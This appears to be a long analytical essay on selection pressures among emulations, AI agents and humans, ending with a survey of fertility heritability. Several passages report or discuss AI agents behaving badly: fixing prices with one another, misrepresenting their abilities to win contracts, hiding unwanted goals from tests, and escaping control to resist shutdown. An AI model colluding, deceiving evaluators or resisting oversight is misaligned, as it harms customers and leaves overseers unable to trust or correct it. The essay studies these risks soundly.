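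Hanson has several reasons to think shared values would be hard to maintain and involve tradeoffs. Values may be inseparable from the rest of a mind, whereas he suspects Shulman pictures them as a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Genetic and cultural evolution have also long adapted humans to work in loyal teams. Hanson reasons that if more loyalty had no drawbacks, people would probably have it already, so increasing it further might make them less mentally agile. Even minds that agree perfectly on values can coordinate poorly, as when two drivers who both want to avoid a crash swerve the same way.

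A lineage that relied on a single saved state would also learn slowly, because it would lose what each spur learned. Copies that lasted long enough to adapt to their work would learn more, but there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. And the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist, just as a decathlon champion would lose most events to athletes who train for only one.

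Shulman's definition allows for specialists, because it requires shared aims but not a shared job. A superorganism could keep one saved state for its lawyers and another for its engineers, as a body has both nerve cells and liver cells. It would have to keep the two groups' values aligned, which is the difficulty Hanson has in mind. Designed AI systems may avoid some of this difficulty. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that AI firms could merge what their copies learn, and that this would transform how organisations accumulate knowledge. Nobody knows how to merge what copies of a scanned brain learn.

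Identical workers also tend to fail together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their own version of a shared project. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million jobs they submitted.

Hanson's alternative is weakest where no court can enforce a contract. Shulman gives the example of a lineage that has spent heavily on improving its workers. If anyone can copy them freely, their wages fall to subsistence and the lineage never recovers its costs. Patents might help, but piracy would be extremely tempting because labour makes up so much of the cost of doing business. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying without a court order, and a stolen copy that stayed loyal to its lineage would be a poor worker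 for the thief. Lineages would have even less legal protection in politics and war.

However, copies may not need to be devoted to their lineage to show restraint. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. If self-interested copies can keep prices up this easily, a lineage might be able to limit its numbers even if no member is willing to die for it.

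### How large the groups might be

Hanson argues from the past that values are more unified within a brain than within a family or species, and within a team or firm than within a nation. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would cover a whole civilisation. But every earlier organisation larger than a single body had to recruit members who already had their own aims. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body have nearly identical DNA and cooperate well for decades, so large numbers alone don't prevent unity if the members start out the same and have little chance to change.

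Hanson partly concedes this in a note added to the reply. He expects each range of tasks to have an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers are copies of one intensively trained emulation. These copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better. Reason reports that Hanson expects lineages of possibly billions or even trillions of copies. But if 1,000 lineages shared all wages equally, each would earn only 0.1% of the total, and even a perfectly united lineage would have to deal with 999 others.

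Others would have reason to be wary of a group of copies that acted as one organism. Hanson expects favouritism within lineages to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does today, and he expects firms to adopt strong policies against it. He also expects employers to build teams of people who think differently, copy each team as a whole, and end or retire its members together. A worker's success would then depend more on a few colleagues from other lineages than on a billion distant siblings, so selection might favour loyalty to the team rather than to the lineage.

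If a lineage took over an entire trade, it would have no outside rivals left. Its members would then compete mainly with one another, and any variant that secured more hardware for itself could spread like a cancer. Larger groups are not always more prone to such conflict. Bourke argues that conflict is easier to control in large insect colonies because each worker has less chance of replacing the queen. A superorganism might similarly limit the power to make copies to very few members.

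The evidence from current AI agents about larger groups is mixed. When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the share of proposed changes that reached the final program fell as the teams grew, most steeply with two older models. Two newer models had most of their changes accepted, but mainly because the agents hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial shared work. The teams ran for twelve hours and all the games were bad, so we can infer little from this about what a lineage could achieve after years of training.

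Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject one giant mind and expect a society of many minds. Shulman's mechanism explains why copies of one person might unite, but it does not lead directly to a single mind, because unrelated lineages could join only by agreement. Shulman thinks closely monitored treaties might make this possible, perhaps as a step towards a singleton. The case for superorganisms is therefore strongest for very large groups that do a narrow range of work, especially armies and police forces, where uniform loyalty matters more than variety and there may be no higher authority to enforce a contract.

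## What changes when minds can be redesigned

The lenders in Hanson's story must search among scanned people for someone who will work for little pay, and they get that person's other traits as well. An engineer who could edit minds could instead set the desire for income to zero, leave out traits that don't increase earnings, and test the result the same afternoon. Selection would then act on designs, including ones that resemble no human who ever lived.

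Bostrom described two ways this could cause society to lose what he thinks gives it value, even as it keeps getting more complex and more productive.

### Minds that hire out their functions

In a scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads begin by making many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pressures everyone to adopt one. Firms start renting out excellent arithmetic modules, and doing one's own accounts becomes a hobby. Other firms rent out language modules. Finally, uploads hire executive modules that scan their goals and make their personal decisions for them.

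A mind saves money with each function it hires out. Suppose it has ten functions that each cost $1 a day to run. A specialist firm can supply any of them for 60 cents because its hardware never sits idle, and connecting to the firm costs another 10 cents per function. A mind that hires out three functions costs $9.10 a day instead of $10, and one that hires out all ten costs $7. Once competition has pushed the wage down to $7, a mind that still runs even one function itself costs $7.30, which is more than it earns. By then, little may be left of the original person except their goals and their money.

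The result could be a society full of structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but with nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states. Most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and would close it without guilt if it no longer served anyone. Bostrom considers such a society a disaster because the machines in it would not be conscious. He does not mind that they would have replaced biological humans.

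The scenario fails if connections are expensive. In the example, minds would keep their functions if connecting to a specialist cost more than 40 cents a day. Bostrom grants that the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind, since an arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module. But he sees no strong reason to expect this. The human design may be best only for neurons inside a skull, and software can copy modules at will and send large amounts of information between parts of different minds.

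A small experiment shows how selection can remove a part that uses a lot of computation. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred tiny language models that reproduced with occasional errors, and favoured those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation. In one lineage, the computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Because the models could copy themselves without it, they lost their attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate distant parts of a text (unrelated to conscious attention). The models only had to reproduce, so the result provides little evidence about how much of a mind an employer would pay for.

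Lower costs alone also don't explain why consciousness would disappear. If consciousness depends on how a whole system processes information, a network of rented modules might be conscious too. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious because everything would be easy for it, so unconscious routines would be enough. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks this underestimates competition, since rivals would keep creating hard problems for one another. If consciousness helps with hard and unfamiliar problems, competition might preserve it. But nobody knows whether it helps, or whether an unconscious design could solve the same problems at lower cost.

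### Minds that only work

In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds remain conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Humans enjoy jokes, love, games, art, conversation and sport partly because these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. These pleasures might not help in a future economy, where the fittest mind might be one that works without a break at a drab, repetitive task to improve the eighth decimal place of a measure of output.

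Hanson's defence of leisure does not apply to redesigned minds, because it depends on human brains getting tired. If an emulation works twelve hours a day, a design that keeps up the same pace around the clock gets twice as much done on the same hardware. Mind-wandering may still be useful for noticing unexpected problems, but an engineer might be able to preserve that ability without the enjoyment.

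Minds that only work need not be miserable. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's later book considers whether selection would favour minds that like working, whether happiness makes them work harder, and how much present unhappiness comes from things they would be spared, such as injury. One participant in the discussion argues that minds that care about pleasant surroundings would lose to minds that are indifferent to them and devote all their capacity to the job. Another replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That reply works for an emulation, which can already enjoy a view, but a designer starting from scratch would have to pay for the hardware needed for that enjoyment.

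Hanson, quoted in the discussion, asks people not to disown such descendants too quickly. He argues that foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial societies, so people today should first study what future minds would enjoy and take pride in, and how those minds would criticise the present. This is sensible advice for judging minds that work all the time and find it satisfying, but it doesn't help in judging the Mindless Outsourcers, who may have no point of view to study.

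Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents for beings that keep both consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. He points out that they could be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose eudaemonic agents and pure workers start with equal wealth, but the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 1% a year and the workers' by 3%. After a century, the eudaemonic agents are about 2.7 times as rich as when they started but own only about 12% of the two groups' combined wealth.

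Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the pure workers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares about the number of good lives, rather than their share of the total, might be fairly content. But both views depend on the richer and more powerful side continuing to respect the other's property. Bostrom doubts that it would, and his remedies rely on changing which kinds of mind have an advantage.

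### Could art survive as a signal?

Evolution has not always removed extravagance. Peacocks grow enormous tails, and people write poetry, throw parties and have landed on the Moon, partly for prestige. Biologists explain much of this as costly signalling. A display is convincing evidence of a hidden quality if only those who have the quality can manage it. Play, art or even consciousness might therefore survive among future minds as ways to advertise their abilities.

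Suppose a mind can earn an extra $100 by convincing a client that it is capable. Composing an elaborate piece of music costs a capable mind $30 and a less capable one $150. Only the capable mind gains from composing, so the client can trust the music as a sign of capability.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that signalling would save what people value:

- Many of nature's most flamboyant displays serve to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves do not need mates.
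- Advanced minds might have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.
- Not every costly display is worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

The point about auditing is the most damaging. If an auditor can certify the capable mind for $1, the mind saves $29 and stops making music. Auditors cannot yet judge an AI system's reliability by inspecting its internals, because today's systems are largely opaque. But they can run thousands of tests on a copy, which is still likely to cost less than a symphony.

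The point about mates is weaker. Schwitzgebel thinks sexual selection among future minds might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, and group selection might favour loyalty and companionship. Even without sex, people may choose minds for their charm. A virtual friend that tells good jokes will attract more customers than a dull one, and its developer will make more like it. Humour could then survive because people pay for it, whether or not the system enjoys it.

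### When competition produces recognisable values

Competition helped produce love and play, so it did not always destroy them. Beren Millidge starts from this point in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, which responds to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander fears that Malthusian competition among AI systems would remove every value except success at competing.

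Millidge notes that plankton live in about as Malthusian a world as there is, yet no perfect plankton has replaced all the others. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns and takes energy away from other abilities. Each new species also creates openings for others. When one type becomes very common, its rivals and predators adapt to it and its advantage shrinks, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Competition can therefore maintain variety, whereas the simple formula for selection advantage assumes that one type stays ahead however common it becomes.

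Millidge explains human values in a similar way. Affection helps animals that can rescue one another, and curiosity makes them explore. Anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Each generation then learns habits of cooperation from ideas such as honour and justice, so it doesn't have to discover those habits for itself.

A standard example from game theory shows when honesty is the better strategy. Suppose two minds trade repeatedly. Each gains 3 units from a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the honest one gains nothing. After one betrayal, both cheat in every later round. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, two honest partners can expect 30 units each in total, while a mind that cheats in the first round can expect 14. Cheating becomes the better strategy when the chance of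 another round falls below 50%. A spur that lasts an hour may never meet its partner again, so it has little reason to be honest unless cheating would harm its lineage's reputation.

Millidge writes that for values like these to evolve, agents need roughly equal power, gains from working together, good communication and memories of how others behaved. They also need limited computing power, because a rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for agents that cannot work out the consequences of every theft.

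AI systems could fail to meet these conditions. One might become too powerful for the others to punish. A system with enough computing power could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it. Agents with a single obsessive goal would find less to trade than humans, who want many things. If systems could merge, they might not need to cooperate as separate agents. If they could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible. They would then be very cooperative, but would no longer need many of the values that evolved to prevent cheating.

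Critics on LessWrong doubt that the result would be recognisable. One thinks evolution could have given tool-using animals social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another accepts that machines might develop trust, reputations and even something like affection, but sees no reason why these would extend to humans or why the machines would be conscious. This critic says that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody cares about a company for its own sake, and a world of only companies would be dead. A third argues that copying and merging change the outcome, because a system that gets more chips can use them to run more of itself instead of looking for partners.

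Millidge's argument is a good reply to the claim that competition destroys cooperation, but a much weaker reply to Bostrom's fear that consciousness and enjoyment could disappear, since cooperating machines might not need them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), focuses on whether good values have an inherent disadvantage, for example against values devoted only to expansion.

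### AI came before emulation

Hanson's scenario assumed that emulations would arrive before AI that could do most human work, but AI has advanced far ahead of emulation. Nobody is close to emulating a human, while the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code for Hintze's study and ran every experiment. Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results.

The argument about wages applies well to designed systems, because they are just as easy to copy and need not be paid more than their running costs. Selection for patience and careful betting would act on the systems' owners, as it would on the owners and lenders in Hanson's economy.

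Hanson's predictions about personality mostly do not apply to AI systems, which get their dispositions from training and instructions rather than from a scanned person. His argument that the first workers would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment does not apply either, because creating a designed system requires no volunteers.

The case for superorganisms applies only partly to copies of one AI model, because the copies can receive conflicting instructions, as they did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment.

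Consciousness is harder to assess. An emulation would copy a conscious person's brain in detail, so many people would presume that it was conscious too. If they are right, selection would have to remove that consciousness to produce Bostrom's uninhabited society. A designed system may never have been conscious, so an economy of such systems could resemble that society even if no upload had ever outsourced a mental function.

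The new order of events also changes who chooses. In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson is somewhat hopeful because capitalists now make, own and shape AI systems, which he thinks could allow a faster and cleaner transition to an AI economy. Others think the danger comes from competition between those owners.

### Breeders or blind selection

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals would give their systems more autonomy and adopt whichever worked best. Hendrycks expects those systems to be good at deceiving people and gaining power, and to have weak moral constraints. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because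 a company that held back would lose to rivals that did not.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet them, yet breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. The conditions do not specify who or what decides which individuals multiply. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring, but under domestication humans control reproduction and spread the traits they want.

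By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated. Developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw, and they have good reason to reject one that is openly deceitful or power-seeking. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal drone. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

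They also argue that AI development differs from evolution in ways that make predictions from biology less reliable. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, whereas firms borrow ideas from one another, so AI lineages mix. Engineers can also make large changes at once and partly foresee the effects. A useful trait can therefore spread to rival systems even if the lineage it came from doesn't grow. This is also a problem for models that treat each lineage of copies as a separate competitor.

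Market competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Airlines have advertised their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become much safer, although critics once predicted that competition between suppliers would lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

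The potatoes are a more serious problem for this argument than they may seem, because breeders can select only for what they observe. Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters", in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. A developer who keeps whichever system behaves best in tests will select for good behaviour in tests, but that system may behave worse elsewhere if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

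Boudry and Friederich reply that a system has a reason to hide selfishness only if it is already selfish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, it would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection alone would create hidden selfishness. But systems might acquire unwanted goals from their training, and selection could then favour the systems that hid those goals best. Boudry and Friederich themselves cite reports of AI systems that deceive without their programmers having intended it.

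Both sides agree that AI systems could develop the drives Hendrycks fears if they escaped human control and reproduced without supervision. This could happen if the systems varied and had to compete for money and computing time, and the drives would include resistance to anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich compare such an escape to a domestic animal going feral. They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development. Selection would then still be directed, but it would serve the systems' aims, which might differ from ours.

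### Experiments on AI selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of selection in a market. It simulated populations of 20 AI agents solving arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. Prompts therefore varied, passed to the next generation and affected which agents survived.

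Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one with the average starting accuracy of 37% could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a word or part of one.)

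| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents in the second market became less accurate, though nobody paid them to be wrong. This happened because writing cost money, and the model makes more mistakes when it does not write out its working. The agents' prompts came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so they cannot have planned this change. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

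The version without selection helps to separate the effects of selection from those of rewording. Accuracy seemed to rise in that version too, though the change was not statistically significant, so rewording may account for part of the improvement in the first market. Rewording cannot explain the second market's fall to 10%, because that change was in the opposite direction.

This result supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce traits nobody wants, but it also fits the comparison with breeding, because a buyer who checked the answers would have preserved accuracy. But buyers do not always check, and for some work they cannot. Pilgrim and colleagues also expect pressure to use fewer tokens in most real AI systems, because computing costs money or is limited in nearly all of them.

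Consciousness and enjoyment would be unpriced traits, as accuracy was in the second market. If enjoying a task makes a mind better at it, selection will preserve enjoyment even if no employer cares about it. But selection will tend to remove enjoyment that uses hardware and adds nothing to output, even if every employer would mildly prefer happy workers.

Other experiments suggest that the starting model matters as much as the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a giving game for ten generations, and the most successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those that used GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. Those agents changed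 because each rewrote its own instructions after reflecting on its results, not because some were selected over others.

AI agents may also multiply without anyone telling them to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world gathered energy that they could use to reproduce. They reproduced without being instructed to, some as soon as they could and others after saving up energy. The paper presents this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but the models may simply have learned from human writing what creatures in such a world usually do. Selection depends less on the reason than on the difference in behaviour, provided that the offspring inherit it.

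In digital systems, more accurate inheritance leaves less variation for selection to act on. Hintze points out that a model that copies its own file exactly can multiply but cannot evolve. The tiny models in the study evolved because their copies contained errors. In one population that started with very poor copying, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, because models that copied themselves more accurately left more working offspring. Unlike an organism, a digital system could reduce its copying errors to zero, which would stop its evolution. Parts of the models that did not affect their success decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts of this kind, and after 300 steps its model could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

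Hintze also finds that a large language model cannot yet train its own offspring at a practical cost, and that anyone trying this in secret with a current model would be easy to detect. Random copying errors are therefore an unlikely route to feral AI for now. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents needed only new instructions to vary, which takes far fewer resources than training a new model. Bostrom notes that variation could also come from recombining modules, adding abilities or learning, none of which an error-correcting code would prevent. A system that copied its file exactly but let each copy revise its instructions could meet all three conditions for selection.

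### How many digital minds there might be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) forecasts how many AI systems will have enough of five mind-like traits to be natural candidates for moral concern. The traits are stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The forecast does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. Shiller estimates the demand for each use, from virtual friends to military drones, and adds up the results.

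| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The high estimate assumes that every use reaches the top of its likely range at once. Shiller's abstract gives a lower figure for 2050, in the hundreds of millions, so even the central estimate is rough.

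Shiller's median forecast for the number of digital minds grows by about 12% a year between 2035 and 2050, doubling roughly every six years. In Hanson's simple growth model, the number doubles about every ten months. The forecasts differ because Shiller expects people to create digital minds to meet human needs, and most of those needs have limits. Someone with three virtual friends may not want a fourth, however cheap it is. Shiller separately estimates that, if computing grows fast, 0.1% of AI computing capacity could run 284 billion digital minds in 2050. If the population stops growing because people want no more digital minds, it is not in Malthusian equilibrium.

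Research and office work have no such obvious limit, which is partly why the mean for 2050 is nine times the median. But the systems that do this work may be the least likely to count as minds. Shiller contrasts the person-like workers of *The Age of Em* with a future in which a few AI overseers manage a great many specialised tools. If tools are cheaper than person-like workers, the economy could grow enormously without adding many digital minds.

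Shiller expects people to build relatively few "free agents", systems that choose their own goals and can work for their own benefit, because there is little reason to build them and they could be dangerous. The forecast also leaves out any reproduction by these agents, which is the case that worries Boudry and Friederich most. Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage that reproduces faster than it dies would restart competition for everyone, including minds with no interest in reproducing. Hardware and energy, rather than human demand, would then limit the number of minds.

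## Fertility, inheritance and embryo choice in engineered humans

Bostrom's prediction that people would in time evolve a direct desire for descendants has a precedent. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that contraception would bring this about. People who want sex but not children can avoid having them, so people who want children leave more descendants, and the wish for children spreads if those descendants inherit it.

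Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argued against campaigns that ask people to limit their families voluntarily. People who comply have fewer children than people who ignore the request, so each generation contains fewer people inclined to comply. Hardin adds that this happens whether children get the attitude from their genes or their upbringing. He quotes Charles Galton Darwin as saying that the change might take hundreds of generations. A formula that animal breeders use gives a much shorter time.

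### The breeder's equation

response = heritability × selection differential

The response to selection is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that is due to genetic differences. The selection differential is the gap between the trait's average in the whole parental generation and its average among those who become parents, counting each parent once per child.

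Suppose 25 women have 40 children between them.

| Children per woman | Women | Children in these families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |

The average woman has 1.6 children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.6, because large families contribute many children and childless women contribute none. The difference between these averages, one child, is the selection differential. For family size, it always equals the variance divided by the mean, which are both 1.6 here.

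If the heritability is 0.2, the response is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 children. The next generation has 1.8 children per woman if nothing else changes. If the variance rises in proportion to the mean, the following generations have 2.0 and 2.2. Fertility would pass the replacement level of about 2.1 in three generations, or roughly 90 years. This is much faster than Darwin expected because selection can act on existing differences in how many children people have, without a new instinct having to evolve first. The equation assumes that these differences are partly genetic.

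### How heritable is family size?

Selection tends to use up heritable differences in fertility, since a gene that reliably led to more children would have spread to everyone long ago. The heritability of fertility seems to have been close to zero before the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. It then rose, according to evidence reviewed in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018). Twin studies of Danish women born between 1870 and 1910 estimated it to be near zero at first and as high as 0.4 or 0.5 during the transition. A likely reason is that once couples could control how many children they had, differences in how much they wanted children, or how carefully they planned, began to affect family size.

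Estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations vary widely. Collins and Page give a usual range of 0.2 to 0.4, while *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports anything from zero to just over 0.4. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a figure of about 0.15 from a study of birth intervals. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) compared the DNA of unrelated women instead of studying twins, and attributed about 10% of the variation in number of children to common genetic variants. A later study of 785,604 people, described by the MRC Epidemiology Unit, linked 43 regions of the genome to number of children.

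The resemblance between parents' and children's fertility offers a simpler check, because it includes the effects of upbringing as well as genes. In developed countries, people have about 4% more children for each extra sibling they have, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. In the example, the average child comes from a family one child larger than the average family, so fertility would rise by 4% of 1.6, or about 0.06 children, per generation instead of 0.2. It would take about eight generations to reach replacement level.

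Twin studies may give higher figures because twins grow up in the same years, whereas a disposition that led to a large family in a mother's time may have little effect in her daughter's. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s.

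### Will large families bring back population growth?

The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries past the demographic transition fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page kept the rest of the UN's method but replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation. They set heritability at 0.3 and assumed that the variance in family size equals the mean, so the selection differential is always one child. A generation spans six five-year steps, so selection adds 0.05 children per woman every five years.

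| Median projection for 2100 | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Collins and Page acknowledge that this leaves out new technologies and ways of life that might reduce fertility further. Such changes have been common. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad recovery, but fertility in most of those countries has since fallen. Recent projections cited in *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* put world fertility in 2100 at 1.66 to 1.75, lower than in either column of the table.

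*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how new ways of life and inherited preferences interact. According to a review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, people in the model inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents but may copy their way of life from others. At the start, 80% would prefer a small family, but fertility stays high because they have no examples to follow. When a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly among them and average fertility falls. The minority who prefer large families then become a larger share of each generation, and fertility recovers.

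In a simplified version, 20 of every 100 women have 1.25 daughters each, the other 80 have 0.75, and all daughters have as many daughters as their mothers did. After three generations the population has fallen from 100 to 73, but just over half are of the high-fertility type. The population then grows, and by the seventh generation it is above 100 again. Kolk and colleagues find that low fertility can persist only if new ways of life keep appearing fast enough to attract people who resisted the earlier ones.

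*Aggregating the Fertility Transition* reports data from 40 developing countries that fit a similar pattern, in which the changing mix of families first helped fertility fall and later slowed the decline. An effect that can slow the decline may not be able to reverse it.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that a recovery also depends on how many children stay in the high-fertility type. If nobody joins from outside, the type shrinks whenever

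share of daughters who stay × daughters per woman < 1

In the simplified version, if only 75% of the high-fertility women's daughters follow their mothers, each high-fertility woman is replaced by 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.94, women like herself. Both types then decline, and they may do so even if some people join the high-fertility type from outside. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of these daughters stay. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those switch to the high-fertility type. High-fertility women eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but it still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

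Fertility may also fall in groups where it is now high. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in surveys from 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility was falling in every group. They object that Collins and Page's model implies rising fertility in every country past the demographic transition, which does not match the experience of rich countries over the past half century.

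In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that Caplan and many others are confident that selection will soon end the fall in population. One of the two writers of the 2018 projections replied there with the more modest claim that forecasts should include heritability as a force against the decline. This claim is easier to defend, because the evidence supports some upward pressure on fertility but does not show that it outweighs the downward pressures.

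### Groups that keep their children

The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, even though religious communities are the usual example of groups that might come to dominate the population by having large families. Religious women in the United States do have more children than others, but their higher fertility did not make up for the people who left or never joined. Arenberg and colleagues report that completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s.

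Stricter religious groups keep a larger share of their children as members. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, have five or more children per family, and roughly 85% of the children join the church as adults. With 2.5 daughters per woman, about 2.1 Amish women replace each woman, and the community doubles in less than a generation. It would grow even if half the children left, since it needs to keep only 40% to maintain its size. A group averaging three children per woman would need to keep two thirds.

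There are only about 400,000 Amish, so they would need almost ten more doublings to match the present population of the United States. At one doubling every 20 to 25 years, this would take about two centuries. Throughout that time, they would have to maintain their fertility and the rate at which their children stay Amish, even as they grew from a small minority into a large part of the population.

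The effect of people leaving the Amish also depends on why Amish families are large. If the reason is custom, a daughter who leaves will probably have a smaller family, as her neighbours do. If genes contribute, she may want more children than her neighbours do and pass on that preference, so departures would slowly raise fertility outside the group. Departures would also select for people who are content to stay in the community.

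### Selection measured in living people

Geneticists can also check directly whether particular genetic variants are becoming rarer. They combine the small effects of many variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a score for education from about 620,000 variants. They set each variant's weight using data from 278,948 people outside Iceland, then applied the score to Icelanders.

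Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in their score, and men had 0.054 fewer. The main reason was that women with higher scores had their first child later. Leaving out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger removes the relationship between score and family size. Time spent in education explains only part of the effect, because women with higher scores had fewer children than other women with the same schooling.

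Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade, equivalent to 0.04 IQ points. But the score captures under 4% of the variation in education. If all the relevant genes account for 30%, and the unmeasured ones follow the same pattern, the loss is about 0.3 points a decade. Measured IQ in other countries rose by about 3 points a decade in the mid-twentieth century, probably because of changes in the environment. Even the extrapolated genetic decline is only a tenth the size of that rise.

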